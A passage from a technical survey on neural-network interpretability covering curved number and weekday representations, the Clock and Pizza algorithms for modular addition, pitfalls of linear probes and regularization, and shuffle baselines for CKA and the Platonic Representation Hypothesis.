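The model doesn't use the bend in the curve, but it does use $v_2$, the direction with the most variance (the top principal component) at the second number's position. At the first number's position, the principal components had little effect, so the researchers had to search for $u$. A component's rank was therefore a poor guide to whether the model used it, even within one layer of one model.

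The plane alone would not have revealed the method either. A single straight line separates cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is, so a simple linear readout would have been enough. The model instead compares the numbers in small regions and then combines the results.

Hindupur and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism when the model compares three numbers. They claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, and the model may also reach it in other ways. Their conclusion also applies only to comparing numbers. They cite other work in which language models use curved representations of numbers to add, and curved representations of character counts to decide where to break a line.

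### One circle and a dispute about the algorithm

Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same shape but process them differently. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Network A had constant attention, which weights every token equally, and Network B had ordinary attention. Both networks embedded the numbers on circles, with $a$ at $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$.

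There are at least two ways to add on such a circle. The method that the researchers call the Clock adds the angles, using identities such as

$$\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb=\cos w(a+b).$$

This requires multiplying the two inputs, which ordinary attention can do. The other method, the Pizza, takes the midpoint of the two points:

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

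The midpoint lies on a line whose angle is half that of the sum. ReLU units can then double the angle, because they can compute absolute values and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos2t$. The two methods give each candidate answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_c^{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_c^{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is a testable difference. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, so the method fails. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums but the same midpoint. Networks use several circles partly to cover such cases.

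Zhong and colleagues tested each network with its embedding reduced to one circle at a time. Network A's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while Network B's did not depend on the difference. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in Network A's scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, which could have looked convincing to someone who tested only that formula.

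Network A had three extra circles that were clearly visible in its embedding but contributed little to its answers. Using only these circles, the network's accuracy was 16.7%. Without them, it was 91.4% according to the main text and 99.7% according to a footnote, compared with 100% for the full network. The researchers suspect that these circles helped early in training and that the network later relied on them less.

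Later work disputes that the two networks run different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. Their starting point is that each neuron in the first hidden layer receives an input close to

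$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi'),$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are constants for that neuron. If $\phi=\phi'$ for every neuron in a group with the same $w$, the group's inputs depend only on $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled. The researchers found this pattern across hundreds of networks with either kind of attention, and also in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released.

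This is a serious objection to the Clock account, which says that attention multiplies the inputs before they reach these neurons. A sum of one term for $a$ and one for $b$ contains no such product. But the match is approximate. The first two principal components of each group explain more than 99% of its variance, and the remainder could contain a product. The score for the correct answer also depends strongly on $a-b$ in Network A and only weakly in Network B, so their later computations could differ even if they share a first layer. A direct test of the objection would be to delete everything outside the two main components of each group and check whether Network B keeps both its accuracy and its weak dependence on $a-b$.

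### When following the curve works better

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that a curved shape can matter. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. The output probabilities also formed a loop, because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days. They did the same for months, letters and ages, though letters and ages form open curves.

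They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and then Wednesday became the most likely answer. On straight paths, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. This happens because straight paths pass closer to the centre, where no day stands out. On a perfect circle, the midpoint between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is $\cos(\theta/2)$ times the radius from the centre, which is only 0.22 of the radius for days three apart.

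The table compares the two kinds of path. The correlations measure how well distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The deviations measure how far the outputs were from that curve during steering, so lower values are better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
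| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The resulting paths followed the activation curve much better than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. But the search covered only 32 leading principal components of the space in which they had fitted the curve, so it shows that the curve is a good route among the prominent directions and leaves open whether fainter directions could produce the same outputs.

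These results are compatible with those on number comparison. To compare two numbers, a model needs only the size of each. To name a day, it has to favour one of seven answers and rank the neighbouring days sensibly, and a loop gives each day its own direction for the model to read. The choice of layer also matters. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so layer 28 is close to the output, and the experiment steered the answer itself. The researchers say they have not tested broad behaviours such as refusal, or quantities that a model computes on the way to some other answer, like the numbers in the comparison task.

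### Finding out which structure a network uses

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the network's behaviour instead of a picture of its activations, by listing what the network can do and checking whether the structure found controls each ability. In their example, changing the top components would alter the easy answers but not the hard ones, which shows that something is missing. Interventions alone don't guarantee that researchers will notice such a gap, because they usually choose what to intervene on by looking at the prominent directions first. A strong push along one direction can also mask the contribution of others, making that direction look like the only one that matters.

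Researchers can test whether a prominent structure is enough by running the network with only that structure, then with everything except it. The first run shows what the structure can support, and the second shows what the network can do without it. Both runs need inputs as varied as those the claim covers, since the bracket models passed the first test on familiar strings but failed it on others. A claim about a whole mechanism should also predict which inputs the network will fail on when part of it is missing, as the Pizza formula did.

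A curve needs a more specific test, with two interventions. The first changes the activation only along the straight direction that best tracks the quantity. The second keeps the value along that direction fixed and changes the activation's other coordinates on the curve. If the output follows the first change but does not respond to the second, the bend plays no part in that output, though the network may still use it for another task. If copying the whole activation at the same site has a much larger effect than copying the proposed structure, the structure is incomplete. If it has a much smaller effect, as at the first number's position in Qwen, other parts of the activation counteract the change, and it is too early to call them unused.

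## Training a probe to test whether a network uses a property

To intervene on a property, researchers need a direction to change, and they often use the weights of a trained linear probe. Even if the probe is accurate, the network may not use the property, or may not use it along the probe's direction. The risk of either error depends on the labels, the type of probe, the penalty on its weights, the layer, and the data used to measure accuracy.

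### Removing what a probe finds

An early test of whether accuracy reflects use came from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, which predicts a word from the activation at that word's position. For each of six properties, such as part of speech, they took these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the property from the last layer's activations.
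2. Replace each activation $h$ with $(I-W^{+}W)h$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The classifier's weights now give zero on every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

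| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
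| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet removing the boundaries did not hurt the network's performance. Removing part of speech hurt it a lot, but most of the damage disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct labels and retrained the output layer. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (a rank correlation of about 0.09), though six properties are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The damage is also hard to compare between properties. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 directions and left only 30, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

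This experiment doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. Removing the same information from the middle layers had a larger effect. So BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and only retain them in the last one.

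### Labels

Sometimes the labels correlate with something much simpler than the property. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on language models that also handle images, to tell whether a text prompt was a navigation puzzle or a logical expression. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B and at least 99.9% accurate in BAGEL. But navigation puzzles contain words like "left" and "forward", and logical expressions contain "True" and "and", so a probe could succeed even if the model represented nothing about space. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe using only the activation's value along one random direction was 82.5% accurate on average.

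To remove this shortcut, the researchers used only navigation puzzles and trained probes to predict whether the route ends ahead of or behind its starting point. Always guessing the more common answer would give 67% accuracy. The probes reached 84% in Chameleon-7B, 82.5% in BAGEL and 90% in Emu3, which answered only 12–18% of the same puzzles correctly. In Emu3 the probe did best at the embedding layer, before the model could have worked out a route, so Zhang and colleagues may be premature in inferring that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. Even among navigation puzzles, which words a puzzle contains may partly predict its label.

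A probe can also memorize a label for each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired each real task with a meaningless one. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. A probe can learn the control task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

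$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The control should test for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

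### Type of probe

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to compare probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. On the first of its two main layers, a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer tagged parts of speech with 97.2% and 97.3% accuracy. The linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task and the MLP scored 92.8%, so their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5 points. When the task was to find which word in a sentence each word depends on, the MLP did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

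Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the control task to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%. Penalizing large weights also helped when the penalty was the right strength.

Later work disputes how much selectivity reveals. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has one tag throughout the control task, so the ideal solution is just to memorize each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74% on a control task. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that control accuracy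 depends on whether the activations reveal which word is present, as well as on the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The total is higher if the probe has to memorize many words. This measure helps researchers judge how readily a property can be decoded, but like accuracy, it doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

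### Regularization

The usual purpose of regularization, a penalty on large weights, is to improve a probe's predictions on new data. Emneby and colleagues show that the penalty can also determine whether the probe finds a direction the network uses.

Suppose a probe predicts a continuous property from $n$ activations. Subtract the mean from the activations and from the property, and express each activation in terms of the principal components. Let $z_j$ be the value of activation $j$ along one component, and let $f_j$ be the property's value. The components are uncorrelated with each other, so the total error separates into one problem for each component. The weight $w$ on this component minimises

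$$\sum_j(wz_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2+\lambda\right)=\sum_j z_jf_j$. Dividing by $n$,

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the component and the property, and the variance is that of the component. An ordinary least-squares probe has $\lambda=0$, so it divides by the variance alone. A quiet direction, meaning one with little variance, can then get a large weight from a tiny covariance.

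Some covariance is always there by chance. If a direction has standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and no real relation to a property with standard deviation $\sigma_f$, the covariance in a sample is typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt n$. The least-squares weight is then typically

$$|w|\approx\frac{\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt n}{\sigma_v^2}=\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt n},$$

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter.

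Suppose a probe is trained on 8,000 examples to predict a property with variance 1. The network uses a direction that has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the property, so the probe's weight on it is 0.25. Another direction, which the network doesn't use, has variance 0.0001 and covaries with the property only by chance. The probe's weight on that direction is typically $1/(0.01\times\sqrt{8{,}000})$, or about 1.1. The unused direction then has 95% of the probe's total squared weight.

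The probe's weight on the unused direction hardly affects its accuracy, because on a typical input that direction changes the reading by about 0.01, while the used direction changes it by 0.5. But the weight ruins steering, because the smallest shift that raises the reading by 1 moves the activation by only 0.19 along the used direction and by 0.85 along the unused one, which is 85 times the unused direction's standard deviation. If that weight were zero, raising the reading by 1 would take a shift of 4 along the used direction.

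A penalty of $\lambda=80$ adds only 0.01 to each variance. The weight on the used direction stays at 0.25, while the weight on the unused one drops to about 0.01, or 0.2% of the squared weight. A very strong penalty makes the weights proportional to the covariances, so the probe doesn't simply end up pointing along the loudest direction. (With two classes, the covariances give the difference between the class averages, the usual steering vector.)

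### Results in a small transformer and in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested these predictions on the small transformer that tracks belief states and on Llama-2-7B, where the property was a person's year of birth. In each network they fitted a least-squares probe and about a dozen ridge regression probes with different penalties, and kept the ridge probe whose interventions worked best. For comparison, they used DAS to learn directions from the outcomes of interventions. Intervention loss measures how far the network's output after an intervention is from the output the intended change implies.

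| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
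| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, $\lambda=10{,}000$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(The belief state has two degrees of freedom, so the angles for the small transformer are between planes.)

In Llama-2-7B, as in the small transformer, the probe that decoded best was by far the worst for intervening. The direction that worked best for intervening explained less than a third of the variance in birth year. The researchers fitted each ridge probe only to decode, and used interventions only to choose among the probes. Surprisingly, the chosen direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the DAS direction, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

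High variance alone doesn't explain this, because the chosen ridge probe made little use of the largest component in Llama-2-7B, which has a variance of 25,570. A stronger penalty isn't always better. As the penalty increased, probe loss rose steadily, while intervention loss fell and then rose.

Several checks support the explanation that the least-squares probes rely on unused quiet directions. In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. When the researchers changed the components one at a time, those with the most least-squares weight had little effect on the output. A combination of them might still have mattered, so the researchers used DAS to search the 100 with the most weight for a direction that did, and found none.

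The result for the small transformer may be partly numerical. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ had 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. A variance that small could be entirely rounding error, and a solver that discards directions with near-zero variance would have excluded this one. The result for Llama-2-7B doesn't depend on a direction with such low variance.

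The theory explains why a least-squares probe is likely to go wrong but doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will be right. Even the best ridge probes only partly controlled the output, and Llama-2-7B was the only language model tested. A penalty can also make a probe miss a low-variance direction that the network uses, like those of the hard features in the previous section. In Llama-2-7B, $\lambda/n$ was 1.25, which would reduce the weight on a used direction with variance 0.01 by a factor of 126.

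The theory also covers only continuous properties, whereas most probes predict classes. Tiwari and colleagues found a related problem in a logistic probe, the standard kind for two classes. They varied its penalty and listed the 30 sparse autoencoder latents with the largest weights each time. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the lists changed. The unpenalized probe's list shared about 23 latents with the list for a weak penalty, 18 with the list for a stronger one, and only 4 with the list for the strongest. Researchers who say which features such a probe relies on therefore have to justify their choice of penalty. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing it by the results of interventions. This makes sense for finding a direction to intervene on, provided that researchers then test the direction on examples they didn't use to choose it.

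### Layer

Small differences in probe accuracy between layers are poor evidence of where a network handles a property, though researchers often train a probe at every layer and assume it is the one where accuracy peaks. Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for tagging parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang got the same result with a linear probe, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but selectivity favoured the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it is closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word encodings reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer gained almost nothing from training.

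Even large differences in probe accuracy between layers can mislead about where a network uses a property. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, probes could decode its coarse part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing that information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. With the word visible, probes were over 80% accurate at every layer, yet removal did by far the most damage in the upper layers, lowering word accuracy by 41 points at layer 11.

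### Held-out data

Testing a probe on held-out examples, which it wasn't trained on, is a basic safeguard. It revealed the bad probe in Llama-2-7B but not the one in the small transformer. Emneby and colleagues refitted the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, so anyone comparing them on held-out data would have chosen the ridge probe. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe's direction had almost no effect on the output, yet its held-out loss was 0.00043, about eleven times lower than the ridge probe's 0.0049.

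The difference makes sense given how much room each probe had to fit noise. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ training examples, the standard theory of least squares predicts that held-out loss will be about $1/(1-d/n)^2$ times training loss. For Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 dimensions and 6,400 training examples, that is a factor of 7.7, and the observed factor was 7.6. The small transformer has only 64 dimensions, and the researchers had activations for all 9,840 possible sequences of up to eight symbols. The small covariances that its probe exploited were real and also appeared in the held-out sequences. Held-out data can reveal that a correlation was an accident of the sample, but not whether the network uses a correlation that is real. (Detectors of deception also have to work on new kinds of data, a harder test that comes up later.)

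### Similar probes, different interventions

The probes for Chameleon-7B and BAGEL were about equally accurate at telling navigation puzzles from logical expressions and at predicting where a route ends. Zhang and colleagues also computed the difference between each model's average representations of text and images, and ablated that direction while the model answered text-only questions.

Ablating it at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Ablating it at layer 20 barely changed navigation accuracy, even though probes distinguished the two tasks perfectly at every layer. Before ablation, Chameleon-7B answered only 42% of the navigation puzzles correctly, although each has just two possible answers. Some of the drop at layer 5 may therefore reflect a change in how the model answered rather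 than a loss of spatial reasoning.

BAGEL processes images one way to understand them and another way to generate them, so it has two such directions. A probe using only the understanding direction distinguished the two tasks with 73% accuracy, clearly better than random directions at that layer. But ablating this direction did not selectively harm navigation. Removing 16 directions at once harmed navigation, but harmed the non-spatial tasks even more. Ablating the generation direction was more selective, lowering accuracy on navigation by 16.8 points more than on logical expressions. The negative result therefore applies only to the directions tested for image understanding, and BAGEL may well use spatial information that it represents in other ways.

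Qwen3-VL-8B shows the opposite mismatch. Ablating its text–image direction hurt performance on a spatial task far more than ablating any of 100 random directions did. Yet a probe using only this direction distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 54% accuracy, below the average for random directions.

### Probes for planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) question whether a probe that predicts a model's future output shows that the model is planning. Dong and colleagues had earlier concluded that it does. But a probe could also predict the future output of a model that is just counting 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a later word and to prepare a suitable context for that word.

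In one experiment, language models received the first sentence of a children's story and an instruction to write a second sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe used the activation at the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals the model would name. In Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer.

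The researchers then took a second prompt that led to a different animal and copied its last-token activations into the first run at every layer. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It did less than 10% of the time in every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. A likely explanation is that the first sentence makes some animals more probable, and the probe detected this even though the model hadn't chosen one.

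The evidence doesn't completely rule out planning. The swap worked more often in Llama-3-8B than in the other models, and the model could still attend to the earlier tokens of the first prompt, which might also influence the choice. But the words before the animal were often generic, such as "a small, curious", which suggests the model wasn't planning for a particular animal.

The same researchers found better evidence of planning in a simpler task. Before Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", it has features that represent "accountant". On prompts where the correct article was "an", ablating these features made the model less likely to produce "an".

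### Features of a truth probe

A probe's direction can affect behaviour even when the features most aligned with it have little effect. In the honesty experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the truth probe's direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Ablating that whole direction flipped 18% of the model's answers, but ablating the sparse autoencoder latents most aligned with it flipped only about 6%. Ablating latents that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity was more effective, although it removed less than half as much of the activation's length, so the size of the change does not explain the weak effect of the most aligned latents.

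The formula for the probe's reading shows what alignment leaves out. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and the probe has weights $w$, then

$$w^\top h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

Ranking latents by $|w^\top d_i|$ ignores their activations $f_i$, so a latent that is rarely active can rank first. A large probe weight on a direction along which activations vary little is misleading for the same reason.

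The researchers also selected latents by their actual contribution to the probe's reading, which takes both factors into account. Ablating 16 latents chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as ablating the whole direction. Only 3 of these latents were among the 16 most aligned. So the probe contained information about what drives the model's answers, but ranking latents by alignment alone missed most of it. These results come from one layer of one model, with one autoencoder.

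### What accuracy establishes, and when a failed intervention proves little

An accurate probe shows that a layer's activations contain information about a property, in a form that this type of probe can extract on inputs like those tested. This refutes a claim that the network has discarded the information. Comparing the probe with controls matters as much as its accuracy, because if an untrained network or a random direction can match that accuracy, the result is not evidence of what the network learned.

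A probe that does no better than chance at predicting a property may just be too weak to find it. Low accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the network can't use the property, although Elazar and colleagues write that it does.

If an accurate probe's direction has no effect on the output, the network may still use the property, because the direction may be wrong, as with the least-squares probes. Zhang and colleagues first estimated the text–image direction in Chameleon-30B without passing real images through the model. They ablated it in 19 combinations of layers and strengths and found no selective effect. When they recomputed the direction from real images, ablating it in the middle layers lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles from 57.6% to 24.0% and left accuracy on logical expressions almost unchanged.

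The network may also have other copies of the information or rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still decoded it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may have recovered the property from what was left. A failure at one layer or token is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network, and a failure on one task is weak evidence about other tasks.

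A failed intervention is stronger evidence when researchers know the method can work at that site. Emneby and colleagues chose birth years in Llama-2-7B because earlier work had already found directions there that change the model's answer. The failure of the least-squares direction was therefore evidence against that direction, not against the claim that the model uses birth year. To argue that a network doesn't use a property, researchers should search for a working direction with a method like DAS, cover all the tokens that might carry the property, and check that later layers haven't rebuilt it. A successful search can also mislead, which is a problem for interventions in general.

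## Choosing baselines

Suppose a paper reports that two language models have a CKA of 0.85 at their best-matching layers, and concludes that training led them to similar representations. A small sample might have inflated the score even though the activations are unrelated. The activations might be similar only because both models receive the same text, in which case untrained copies would score just as high. Or the researchers may have searched a thousand pairs of layers and reported the highest score. Ruling out each possibility requires a different baseline. A low score needs a baseline too, because the method may be unable to detect similarity that exists.

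### Shuffling the inputs

Shuffling the order of one layer's inputs, as in the section on CKA, gives the score for unrelated activations. Each layer keeps its width, outliers and effective dimensionality, and only the relationship between the layers disappears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles of $n$ inputs:

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

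where $\mathrm{PR}_X$ and $\mathrm{PR}_Y$ are the layers' participation ratios, measured on the same inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use shuffles to correct the score itself. They compute it for, say, 200 shuffles, add the real score to the list, and take the value 95% of the way up as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

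which is 0 for any score that chance could easily produce and 1 for a perfect match.

The division by $1-\tau$ matters because a small sample also inflates the score of layers that really are related. Suppose that two layers have $d$ units with equal variance and a true CKA of $c$. The calculation for unrelated noise in the section on CKA then becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{cn+d}{n+d}.$$

With 4,096 units, 1,024 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score is 0.85. Shuffled inputs give 0.80, and $(0.85-0.80)/(1-0.80)$ recovers 0.25.

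Another option is a measure whose chance value is known in advance. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) take three inputs at a time and check whether both networks place the same one of two inputs closer to the third. Independent representations agree half the time, whatever the layer width or number of inputs, provided that ties are rare. The score also resists outliers, since moving one input out of a thousand changes it by at most 0.003. In the earlier example, moving one input far enough reduced CKA to 0.01.

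Shuffling treats the inputs as interchangeable. Tokens aren't interchangeable when a sample contains ten from each of 100 documents, so researchers should shuffle whole documents instead. Even a correct shuffle only tests whether the activations are related at all, and two wide untrained networks given the same inputs would pass that test easily.

### The best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare all of them and report the highest score. This can inflate the reported score by chance. For debiased CKA, according to Shi and colleagues, scores over shuffles average 0 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, which is 0.0144 for n = 100 inputs. If the chance scores are independent and roughly normal, the largest of them behaves as follows:

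| Layer pairs searched | Average of the largest chance score | Value it exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| 1,024 (two models with 32 layers) | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

Someone who searched 1,024 pairs and found a score of 0.045 would call it significant by the threshold for a single pair, although chance alone does slightly better on average. The correction is to repeat the search in every shuffle:

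1. Shuffle the inputs once and use the new order for every layer of the second model.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the largest.
3. Repeat many times, and compare the real maximum with these maxima.

In the example, the threshold rises from 0.024 to about 0.056. Shuffling every layer in the same order preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Because of that resemblance, the 1,024 pairs amount to fewer than 1,024 independent chances of a high value. If they amounted to 20, the average maximum would be only 0.027. Using the same order accounts for this without requiring an estimate of the number of independent chances.

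Gröger and colleagues measured CKA between synthetic models made of pure noise, with 2 to 128 layers. The highest raw CKA across layer pairs rose with depth. Retaking the maximum in every shuffle removed the rise, but calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not. Researchers should also repeat in every shuffle any other choice they make by looking at the scores, such as the best token position.

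With 1,024 inputs, every value in the table would be about ten times smaller. Raw CKA's chance level also differs from layer to layer, so a search favours the layers with the highest effective dimensionality. Adding inputs reduces this problem more slowly than it reduces the values in the table.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. They gave vision models 1,024 pictures and language models the matching captions, and measured how often the two had the same nearest neighbours:

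$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest to that of input $i$. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so chance and selection alone could produce such a trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models, drawn from three families of language models and five of vision models. For each pair they took the highest score over all layers, as Huh and colleagues had, and calibrated it against the highest score over all layers in each shuffle.

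After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a similarity score based on Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on neighbour overlap because its average over shuffles is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width of the layers. With $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, this average is about 0.01.

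A version of CKA that emphasizes distances between nearby inputs also showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Video models showed the same pattern, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger ones. The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, and losing a trend after calibration doesn't prove there was none.

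### Why CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues examined two explanations. One is that neighbour overlap depends only on the order of the distances from each input, while CKA also depends on their sizes. If one model's distances were the square roots of the other's, every input would have the same neighbours in both models, but CKA could still be below 1. This difference explained almost nothing. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, the researchers fitted a straight line between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve. The curve typically accounted for only another 0.04% to 0.12% of the mismatch. Most of what remained was irregular disagreement.

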